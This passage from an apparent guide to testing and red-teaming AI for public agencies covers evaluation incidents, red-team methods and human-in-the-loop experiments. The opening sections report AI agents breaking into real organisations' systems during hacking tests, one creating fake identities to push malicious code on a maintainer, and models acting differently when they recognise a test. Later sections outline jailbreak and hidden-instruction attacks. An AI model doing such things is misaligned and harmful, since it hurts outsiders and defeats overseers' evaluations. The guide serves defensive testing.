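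More serious accidents had come to light that summer, all in tests of hacking ability, where developers switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

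The search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Complete logs existed, but nobody had looked at the right ones until then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its hacking exercises internet access, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do and real attackers have that access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of these exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept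 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Several parts of the test bed failed together. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the prompt was sound. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were no longer separate tests. Testers can delete a virtual machine after each run, but that doesn't undo changes an agent has made on the internet.

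AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because no one was watching the evaluation itself. AISI has since begun to add monitoring of its evaluations, and open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

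The guide by NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It advises testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. It recommends that organisations agree in advance how to grade incidents, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report finding an agent on their own systems. It also advises organisations to verify the containment after an incident before they restart.

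The guide defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, without instruction, that breach the limits its operator has set. Actions that an attacker provoked with hostile text count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. If the parking agent emailed the register because of hostile text in a scanned bill, that would be a security failure but not a control incident. If the agent applied for a permit on a neighbouring council's website on its own initiative, that could be a control incident. The council should log both, along with near-misses.

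These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and a parking agent is a modest case. Still, a small council can set up a closed network and name a person who can stop the test. Official advice is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating its general guide to computer security incidents among the next steps.

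### When the model recognises the test

A model in a closed test bed may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. Clues can include an inbox with only six emails, a bank customer called Test User, or a scenario in which every detail points to a crime. If the model behaves better in the test than it would in the office, the agency will underestimate the risk of using it.

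In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to judge 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later models may well do better. However, the study asked the models directly, and a model that answers correctly does not necessarily act on the answer in ordinary work.

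Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic left the full results of one set of extreme scenarios out of its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because the model did this in many of the runs, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in 2025. The scenarios were many variants of only three stories. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in runs where it did not mention it, and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Counting such remarks therefore gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

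The opposite error occurred in the break-ins of 2026, when prompts described the environment as a simulation and the models attacked real systems. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted signs of the live internet as part of the simulation, but it has not determined how far they recognised that the systems were real. AISI reports similarly mixed findings for its own case. Telling an agent that nothing is real can therefore make a poorly isolated test environment more dangerous and its results less informative.

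Testers can partly address evaluation awareness by varying the scenarios, removing obvious giveaways and reading the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. Anthropic also reruns models with targeted changes to the environment and examines their internal workings, which an agency that rents a model usually can't do. Apollo Research, a safety research group, called for better methods of dealing with evaluation awareness in agents. It did so in a comment to NIST listed in its *All Governances Papers*.

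An agency can still run a simple comparison in its own test bed. The council could run the same 200 permit requests twice, once in a realistic inbox and once with a line saying that this is a test. If the agent obeys hostile text in 30 of the realistic runs but only 5 of the labelled ones, its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, and the council should distrust any good result from a setting that looks artificial. If the numbers match, the council has learned less, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

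## Running a red-team exercise

Once the benefits agency has a test plan and a simulated environment, a red team can start attacking its assistant. The agency first recruits testers, briefs them and gives them access. The testers explore the system, attack it systematically and log what they do. Someone then reproduces the failures, grades them by severity, removes duplicates and reports the rest. The developers can then repair the system, and the testers can attack it again.

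Companies have published some of the fullest accounts of this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's practice, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has worked with outside testers since 2022. Neither account compares different ways of red-teaming, so their advice rests more on experience than on measurement.

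### Recruiting testers

A security specialist knows how to make software malfunction, but an experienced caseworker is more likely to notice that a draft decision cites the wrong rule. Microsoft's red team has several times relied on subject specialists to judge output that neither the team nor a language model could assess. OpenAI matches its testers to the product. It prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

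Claimants and welfare advisers know how people write to the agency when they are ill, frightened or struggling with English. They need more training than specialists, and a handful of them cannot represent all claimants.

A crowd can make far more attempts than a small team. In spring 2025 the security firm Gray Swan and Britain's AISI held a month-long public contest in hijacking AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success, not including the cost of running the platform and checking the results.

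Such contests pay bounties, meaning rewards for success. Bounties attract skilled people and keep them trying, but also tempt testers to find the easiest failure and submit many versions of it. They don't pay testers for showing that a dull part of the system withstands attack. A daily fee covers that work too, but a tester paid by the day loses no money by giving up early. The benefits agency could pay a daily fee plus a bonus for the first example of each new kind of failure.

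The agency's own staff can start early and see confidential material, while outsiders have less reason to protect the project. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an internal team go first and show the outsiders which areas are useful to test. They also warn that early access can give outside testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, so an agency should ask about such interests before it hires anyone. For its assistant, the benefits agency might hire two security specialists, two caseworkers from another office, a welfare adviser and a former claimant for three weeks.

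### Briefing and access

In the briefing, testers learn what the system does, which safeguards it has, which harms matter most, how to record a result and what limits apply to their testing. Before a 2026 exercise in Singapore, the organisers banned attacks that guess answers by brute force or overload a system, forbade testers to share answers, and told them how far they could use AI tools (Infocomm Media Development Authority [IMDA], 2026). Testers also attended a training session and practised on a sample application before the exercise.

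Red-teamers may spend days reading disturbing material. Both companies' accounts recommend mental health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need a way to step back when the work becomes overwhelming.

The agency must also decide how much to tell the testers about the system. In black-box testing they see only what an outsider would see, so a successful attack shows that a real attacker could do the same. In white-box testing they know the internals, such as the model's standing instructions and the rules of its filters. This knowledge partly makes up for the red team's limited time, since an attacker may have months to work and a red team only weeks.

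OpenAI gave government testers unusually deep access in 2025, when it worked with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse. It provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models, according to the trade news site CyberScoop.

Timing also involves a trade-off. Testing a model before safeguards are added shows the worst it might do, but the results may be out of date once developers add them. Testing a product in live use covers the whole system, including monitoring and account bans, but by then a failure may already have hurt someone.

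An agency that rents its model can usually show testers its own instructions and filters, but not the model's internals. The benefits agency could let two testers only send documents, which is the access the estranged husband in its threat model has, and give two others a caseworker's login, which the bribed employee has. The remaining two could also read the standing instructions. Every report should state what access the attack required, because an attack that anyone can carry out by sending a letter is more urgent than one that requires a staff login.

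### Exploring, then attacking systematically

Testers begin by exploring the system without a list of harms. When outside testers tried the speech function of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards against this behaviour and a repeatable test for it.

In the systematic phase, testers take each harm in the plan and try each type of attack that could cause it. Most attacks on language models belong to a few broad types:

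| Type of attack | What the tester does | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Wraps a forbidden request in a story, a role or a claim to authority | A caseworker poses as an auditor who needs a colleague's file |
| Gradual approach | Starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one | A caseworker asks about local housing, then about one family's street |
| Disguise | Changes the language, spelling or format so that a filter misses the request | A caseworker asks for an address in another language |
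| Hidden instruction | Puts orders to the model into material it will process | A stranger uploads a letter with invisible text |
| Conventional software attack | Exploits a flaw in the software around the model | A stranger uploads a file that crashes the document reader |

Skilled testers combine attack techniques. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted private data. CyberScoop describes researchers who combined software flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's AI agent half the time.

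Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple attacks. Methods that calculate how each small change to an input affects the model's output take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Handwritten prompts often work just as well, and real attackers are more likely to use them. For example, one image-reading model usually refused harmful requests that testers typed but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text inside a picture.

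A grid of threats and types of attack helps the team see what it has covered. The benefits agency's plan assigns three threats to the red team, which with five types of attack gives 15 combinations. The team excludes two of these because neither the estranged husband nor the fraudsters can hold a conversation with the assistant. It makes 40 attempts at each of the other 13, or 520 in total. 520 attempts using only hidden text would not show whether a bribed caseworker could obtain an address.

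### Automated attackers

Software can automate much of the repetitive work. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT supplies stored prompts, converts them into other formats, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. It can also use one language model to attack another, adjusting each attempt based on the previous reply. This helps a team test more combinations and estimate how often an attack works.

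However, the scoring needs care, because when real failures are rare, most of the failures it reports can be false alarms. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts, of which 20 really succeed, and the scoring model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. Even if it catches every real success, it reports about 120 failures, about 100 of them false, and someone has to read them all to find the real ones. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models can recognise hate speech fairly well but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Deciding whether a letter misstates a rule on carers' benefits is probably closer to the specialised tasks.

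Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed method in which people write the first attacks and a model produces variations. This suits the benefits agency, since its caseworkers can invent a plausible letter from a landlord and a program can then hide the same instruction in 500 different letters. The method still relies on people to think of using a landlord's letter.

### Logging and reproducing failures

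A useful log contains the whole exchange, any documents involved, the versions of the model and its instructions, and what the tester had access to. OpenAI also asks testers for a category, a level of risk and notes on how they judged that level. The log should include failed attempts, because ten successes in 20 attempts and ten in 2,000 call for different responses.

A second person then repeats the attack in a fresh copy of the environment. As in the agent-hijacking tests, one run is not enough. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). IMDA reached the same conclusion from Singapore's 2026 exercise, where the same prompt sometimes produced a leaked secret and sometimes a refusal. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in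 the pictures by hand.

A failure becomes a finding only after a second person has seen it. The report should say how often an attack worked, such as in 3 of 20 runs, rather than that it "works".

### Grading severity

The grade should reflect how much harm a failure could do, how many people it could affect, how easily someone could cause it and whether the harm could be undone. The benefits agency might call a finding critical if an outsider can get an entitled claimant's payment stopped or find out her address. An impolite summary that only a caseworker sees would be minor.

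Two people should grade each finding without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement rate can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose each calls 80% of findings minor and 20% serious. If they assigned grades at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 68% of findings (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement on 75% would be little better than chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

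Disagreements between graders often come from a flaw in the rule they are applying. After each exercise, OpenAI staff have to work out whether an existing policy covers an example. If none does, they either write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. A third person can settle a single case, but an agency that keeps seeing the same disagreement should rewrite its definition of "critical" and grade those findings again.

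### Removing duplicates

Suppose the six testers hand in 140 confirmed reports. In 70 of them, a tester hid text in an uploaded letter, with slightly different wording each time. The other 70 come from eight other weaknesses. If the developers repair the first weakness, they can announce that they have eliminated half of the failures, although eight of the nine weaknesses remain.

At DEF CON in 2023, testers succeeded at the credit card challenge more than 1,000 times. This showed that the task was easy but gave little indication of how many different weaknesses they had found.

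A practical rule is to merge two reports if one repair would stop both attacks. But attacks that look the same can need different repairs. For example, a filter that removes white text from a letter does nothing about an instruction inside a scanned photograph. The team may not know this until it tests the repair, so it should provisionally count the two as one finding but keep both documents.

### Reporting, repair and retesting

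Developers need the exact steps to reproduce each finding. Others should get less detail, because attackers could follow the same steps. A benefits agency, for example, can publish the number of distinct findings, their severity and whether it has fixed them, without printing the wording of the letters that exposed them.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to repair them. This stops testers from judging their own repairs, but it works only if developers have time set aside to make them. A good repair often combines more than one measure. In the video-processing application, for example, the developers updated the outdated component and isolated it from the network, so that the next flaw in it would do less damage.

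The retest starts with the original attack and continues with new variants, since a filter may block only the original wording. Testers should also run ordinary cases. If the agency's new filter rejects every document containing the words "stop payment", it will also reject a bank's letter about a lost cheque. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair with its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks.

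These rounds could go on indefinitely. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe no one can make a system impossible to break, so they aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. The benefits agency tolerates no successful hidden instruction, so it has reason to change the design. For example, one program could extract the facts from uploaded letters in a fixed form, and the assistant would see only those facts.

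Old attacks remain useful as automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on those of its testers, then checked whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely. The benefits agency could run its collection of hostile letters after every update. But the agent-hijacking experiments showed that a system can withstand known attacks and still fail against new ones, so these tests do not replace further red-teaming.

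### The military medicine pilot

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the DEF CON event, later ran exercises for several governments. Much of the public evidence on government red-teaming therefore comes from one organisation's events.

In January 2025, the Pentagon announced the results of one of them, a pilot for its Chief Digital and AI Office. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the armed forces' medical system tested how well three popular language models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions. Unlike hackers, these testers knew what a doctor needs from a summary. They volunteered, worked with fictional patients and did not know which model they were using, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*.

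The participants recorded over 800 findings, about four each. A spokesperson said that these included demographic biases, but gave little other detail. The Pentagon did not name the models, even after the test, so a hospital could not use the announcement to choose between them. The Pentagon also did not say in the announcement how many findings were serious or how many described the same weakness.

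Officials described the findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases", but Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, opened her article with "more than 800 vulnerabilities". A potential vulnerability is a report that someone still needs to confirm. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for testing future suppliers and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. The datasets and playbook may prove more useful than the total number of findings.

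### The CAMLIS exercise

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held another exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design but does not name the partner. Testers came from the 30 highest scorers in ARIA, an earlier NIST pilot. Working in two teams, they attacked products from four owners and tried to cause failures in six risk categories taken from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also judged whether the list was a useful guide for red-teaming.

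WIRED's article *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* made the results public. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers wrote in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The Decoder puts the number of participants at around 40. Company representatives also attended, which may explain why the figure is higher than the pool of 30.

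The government never published its report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, while a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the only explanations come from anonymous sources.

The companies could learn from what they saw at the event, but an agency considering buying one of the products could not. NIST's risk list was also not tested publicly, and testers reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use.

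The organisers picked people who had already proved good at breaking AI systems, so the exercise suited a threat model with skilled attackers. It provides little evidence of how often an office worker would run into the same failures by accident.

### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore took the opposite approach in late 2024 and told its testers to behave like ordinary users. IMDA and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asia-Pacific countries. They tested four language models for cultural stereotypes, first in English and then in a language of their own country, for nine languages in all. Before the event, each country's testers chose the kinds of bias that concerned them most. India's group, for example, added caste to the organisers' list.

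One tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, repeating local stereotypes about each group. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that testers flagged 2,209 responses as biased and that annotators, who graded the results, accepted 1,335 of them. In an online round, 308 people flagged 3,104 responses, and annotators accepted 1,887.

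Annotators accepted 67.2% of the responses that testers flagged in the regional languages, but 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that guardrails are weaker outside English, but cautions that the results are only indicative. IMDA's staff graded the English responses and each country's own annotator graded the regional ones, so stricter grading in English could also explain the gap. Both rates also exclude attempts in which the tester flagged nothing.

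The points system affected the results too. An accepted response earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two, and none if it took more than three. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the successes needed only one prompt, but the scoring encouraged testers to submit those. Teams also earned ten points for every ten unique successes, to discourage repetition, but the published rules do not define how different two attempts had to be to count as unique.

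Grading was the hardest part of the project. Annotators had to label each response harmful or not harmful, and several found borderline cases difficult. For example, when a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity, but IMDA's report notes that many people there look for a partner from their own region. Some prompts also forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspects that models may pick whichever group comes first, which testers could check by reversing the order. IMDA recommends clearer guidance and more than one annotator for regional languages.

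The second challenge, in January 2026, avoided most disputes about grading. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make seven simulated applications leak a secret phrase. Each tester had a different phrase, so copying an answer was useless and a program could check every success.

The effect of language depended on the type of attack. When testers disguised a request by changing its characters or format, 22% of attempts succeeded in English and 53% in the regional languages. Social and cultural pretexts worked better in English, where 38% of attempts succeeded, compared with 26% in the regional languages. In one case, a generic question that took 58 attempts in English obtained the secret on the first attempt in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. These rates cannot predict how often a real government chatbot would leak, because the organisers built the applications to be breakable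 and gave at least one of them no meaningful safeguards. But an agency that serves people in several languages has good reason to test its chatbot in each language.

One simulated application used AI to process invoices. The attacker's invoice looked normal to a person, but the AI read a hidden instruction in it to change the account number for the payment.

The secret phrases made the exercise easier to score, because a program can recognise a leaked phrase, but they limited what the exercise could test. A program cannot determine whether a marriage suggestion is prejudiced, so an agency mainly concerned about unfair treatment will still need human graders.

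### Testing the models that agencies use

In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested some of the model families that agencies buy. It covertly tried to obtain plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that all four produced information that GAO said could help someone carry out an attack.

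GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bomb attack or an attack on the electricity grid, and spent less than 12 hours on each platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The short time shows how little effort it took to get past the safeguards. GAO's published summary does not list results by platform, and GAO tested the commercial platforms rather than versions that agencies had set up for their staff. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety. GAO can report to Congress, but it cannot order a company to fix a product.

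The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. In 2025, its chief AI officer told FedScoop that GSA had set up a safety team and developed its own red-teaming method. In March 2026, GSA announced that it would work with NIST on clearer and more consistent tests of models before agencies use them.

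Agencies can treat a red team's warnings very differently, as happened with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, GSA's team tried to reproduce the problem and find its cause. In September 2025 an official said that Grok 4 met the team's guidelines, and GSA offered it to agencies for 42 cents, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

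A few months later, a GSA team circulated a much more critical report. It attributed Grok's safety failures to "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Both judgements may be sound if the teams tested different versions or settings, but the press accounts do not give enough detail to tell. GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, although officials were told to display xAI's logo there.

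Matthew Johnson's team at the Pentagon sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. Johnson, who had led the military medicine pilot, resigned in early 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future".

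## Designing an experiment with people in the loop

The benefits agency's test plan allows caseworkers to sign at most one in ten of the drafts that wrongly stop a payment. An experiment can show whether they stay within that limit, and whether caseworkers and the assistant together make fewer mistakes than either makes alone.

### The three arms

The basic design has three arms, each a set of decisions made under the same conditions. In the first, caseworkers decide without AI. In the second, they see the AI's recommendation before deciding. In the third, the AI's recommendation counts as the decision. The third arm takes no caseworkers' time, because a program can run the AI on every file and record its answers. All three arms use the same files, and experts decide the right answer for each file beforehand.

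In *Man and machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) separates the question of whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge from the question of how its recommendations change the judge's decisions. An algorithm can predict better and still change nothing if judges ignore it. An agency needs all three arms to answer both questions.

Caseworkers remember files, so nobody should decide the same file both with and without AI. The simplest solution is to randomly assign different people to the two arms. If caseworkers chose for themselves, the AI arm might fill up with the keenest staff, and their results would look like an effect of the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends first measuring people's skill at the job and their experience with AI, then randomising within groups of similar people.

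The agency could also randomise the files, so that each caseworker sees the assistant's recommendation for some and not for others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) shows how to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI under such a design. This design needs fewer people because each serves as their own comparison. However, a caseworker who learns from the assistant to look for a carers' exemption may also look for it in the next file, where she has no assistant, which would make the unaided decisions look better than they normally are. Colleagues who swap tips cause the same problem, and the agency may then have to randomise whole offices.

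Conditions should be the same in both staffed arms, apart from the AI. If the AI group also gets a faster search tool and a two-hour workshop, nobody can tell whether the AI, the tool or the workshop improved its decisions. The guidelines suggest giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features switched off.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the background section of *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. The benefits agency should test for both by including some drafts that recommend the wrong decision and others that fail to mention an exemption.

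Caseworkers can also reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this under-reliance, and calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would give a perfect score to a caseworker who rejected every draft. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, therefore requires measuring both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

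Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and the people who review its recommendations accept 60% of its errors and reject 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors, and the reviewers accept 60 of them. They also reject 45 of the 900 correct answers. If the decision is yes or no, rejecting an answer reverses it, so 105 final decisions are wrong. The final error rate is 10.5%, compared with 10% for the AI alone.

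The formula for wrong decision letters multiplied the AI's error rate *e* by the share *a* of its errors that people accept. If reviewers also reject a share *r* of its correct answers, the final error rate is *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*. A 5% rejection rate matters even though it is much lower than the 60% acceptance rate, because it applies to nine times as many cases. Reviewers here would reduce the error rate only if they kept *r* below about 4.4%. A more accurate AI lowers this limit. If the AI were right in 98% of cases and the reviewers behaved as before, they would make 61 wrong decisions in 1,000, compared with 20 for the AI alone.

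The agency may still have good reason to keep the reviewers, because the sum gives every error the same weight. Perhaps the 40 errors they caught would have stopped people's payments, while the 45 they added only let some payments continue for another month. An experiment should therefore report each kind of error separately. It should also count final decisions rather than rejected drafts, because a caseworker who can stop, reduce or continue a payment may reject a wrong draft and still choose a wrong answer.

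### Deciding before seeing the advice

Accepting a wrong recommendation is not always automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake unaided. To separate the two, researchers can ask for a decision before they show the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
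| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a person's first decision agrees with the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose caseworkers receive wrong advice on 100 files. They decide 80 correctly before seeing the advice, then switch to the wrong decision on 20 of those. They get the other 20 files wrong from the start, and the advice matches their mistake. They end up with 40 wrong decisions, but the AI caused only half of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that avoids this problem by counting only the share of correct first judgments that people reverse after wrong advice. In this example, that share is 20 out of 80, or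 25%.

However, asking for a decision first also changes behaviour, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. In practice, the benefits agency's caseworker will see the draft as soon as she opens the file, so a decide-first experiment would probably underestimate how many wrong drafts she signs. The main experiment should follow the order of real work. The agency can add a decide-first arm if it is considering that rule as a safeguard and wants to know whether the extra time is worth it.

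### People, cases and working conditions

Real caseworkers are expensive to recruit. If each file takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who reviews 20 files spends a working day on the experiment, and that day's claims have to wait. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run experiments on people using language models. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

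Students who have just learned the benefit rules lack the experience that helps a veteran caseworker notice when a draft looks odd. But they have no queue waiting, so they may read more carefully. It's hard to predict which effect would be stronger, so the agency can't simply adjust the students' results. It could use students to find confusing instructions before running the experiment with real caseworkers.

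If the agency uses real closed files instead of invented ones, it cannot treat the original decisions as the answer key, because some may have been wrong. Two experts should decide each file again without seeing the original decision, and the agency should drop any files they can't agree on.

Time limits should match those in the office. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the evidence is inconclusive on whether hurried people follow bad advice more often, so an agency that tests people without time pressure has no reliable way to correct for its absence. An agency could give caseworkers the usual 20 minutes per file for a random half of the files and 10 minutes for the rest, to see whether they sign more wrong drafts when hurried.

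Training can also affect the results. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice may gain little from AI but might do well after six months of learning to use it. People's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Caseworkers may start the test too trusting if every practice draft is correct, or too wary if the trainer points out several errors. The agency should give participants the same training it plans to give all staff, and then carry out that plan.

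Participants should also use the same screen that staff will use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. A result from a screen without explanations may not hold once a supplier adds them.

### How many wrong recommendations to plant

The benefits agency expects its assistant to draft a wrongful stoppage of benefits in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. At that rate, an experiment with 1,340 AI-assisted decisions would include only one or two such drafts. That is too few to measure how often caseworkers sign them, so the agency has to plant more.

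With two planted errors in each pack of 20 files, 67 caseworkers would see 134 wrong drafts. If they signed 10% of these, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could well be above the agency's limit. Five errors per pack would narrow the margin to about 3 points. But caseworkers who find that a quarter of the drafts are wrong will start to check everything, which they might not do in an office where errors are rare.

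One compromise is to vary the number of planted errors, so that nobody can tell how many are left, and to begin with a run of correct drafts. A smaller group could receive packs with very few errors, which would show whether people become less careful when mistakes are rare. The errors should come from the assistant's failures in earlier tests, because errors invented by staff may be too easy to spot.

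The agency can combine the two rates *a* and *r* from such an experiment with the value of *e* from its benchmark. The experiment's overall error rate means little, since the agency chose how often the AI would be wrong. The rate *r* matters more than the test plan assumed. If most of the 200,000 drafts a year rightly leave a payment alone, caseworkers who turn even 1 in 10,000 of these into a stoppage would use up nearly the whole limit of 20 a year. An experiment of this size cannot measure such a rare mistake, so the agency would also need to check real stoppages after launch.

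### How many decisions to collect

Suppose unaided caseworkers make the wrong decision in 10% of the files, and the agency wants to notice if the AI raises this to 15%. It needs about 680 independent decisions in each arm. The calculation uses two conventions:

- The 5% level limits false alarms. If the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a "significant" result in 5% of such experiments.
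- Power of 80% limits missed effects. If the error rate really rose from 10% to 15%, the experiment would detect it four times out of five.

Statistical tables translate these into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two error rates, the number of decisions per arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The part in square brackets describes how much the outcomes vary by chance, which here is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175. The squared difference between the rates is 0.0025, so the result is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, detecting small effects takes large samples.

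"Independent" means that one decision gives no information about another. Twenty decisions by the same caseworker are not independent, because a careful caseworker tends to get more of them right than a careless one. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each caseworker decides 20 files, the agency has to multiply the sample size it calculated for independent decisions by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. It then needs about 1,330 decisions and 67 caseworkers in each arm.

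Giving each caseworker more files reduces the number of caseworkers needed by less than one might expect. With 40 files each, the agency would still need 51 caseworkers per arm. Files also vary in difficulty, so if everybody decided the same 20, the results might depend on a few unusually hard ones. Each caseworker should therefore get a random selection from a larger pool, such as 300 files.

The guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the number to 113 caseworkers per arm. That suits a researcher who wants to announce a discovery, but an agency checking for harm has more to fear from missing a real effect than from a false alarm, so it may prefer to spend the money on statistical power. Raising the power to 90% at the usual 5% level takes 90 caseworkers per arm. According to the guidelines, the agency would need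 about four times the original sample to find out whether the AI affects new and experienced staff differently.

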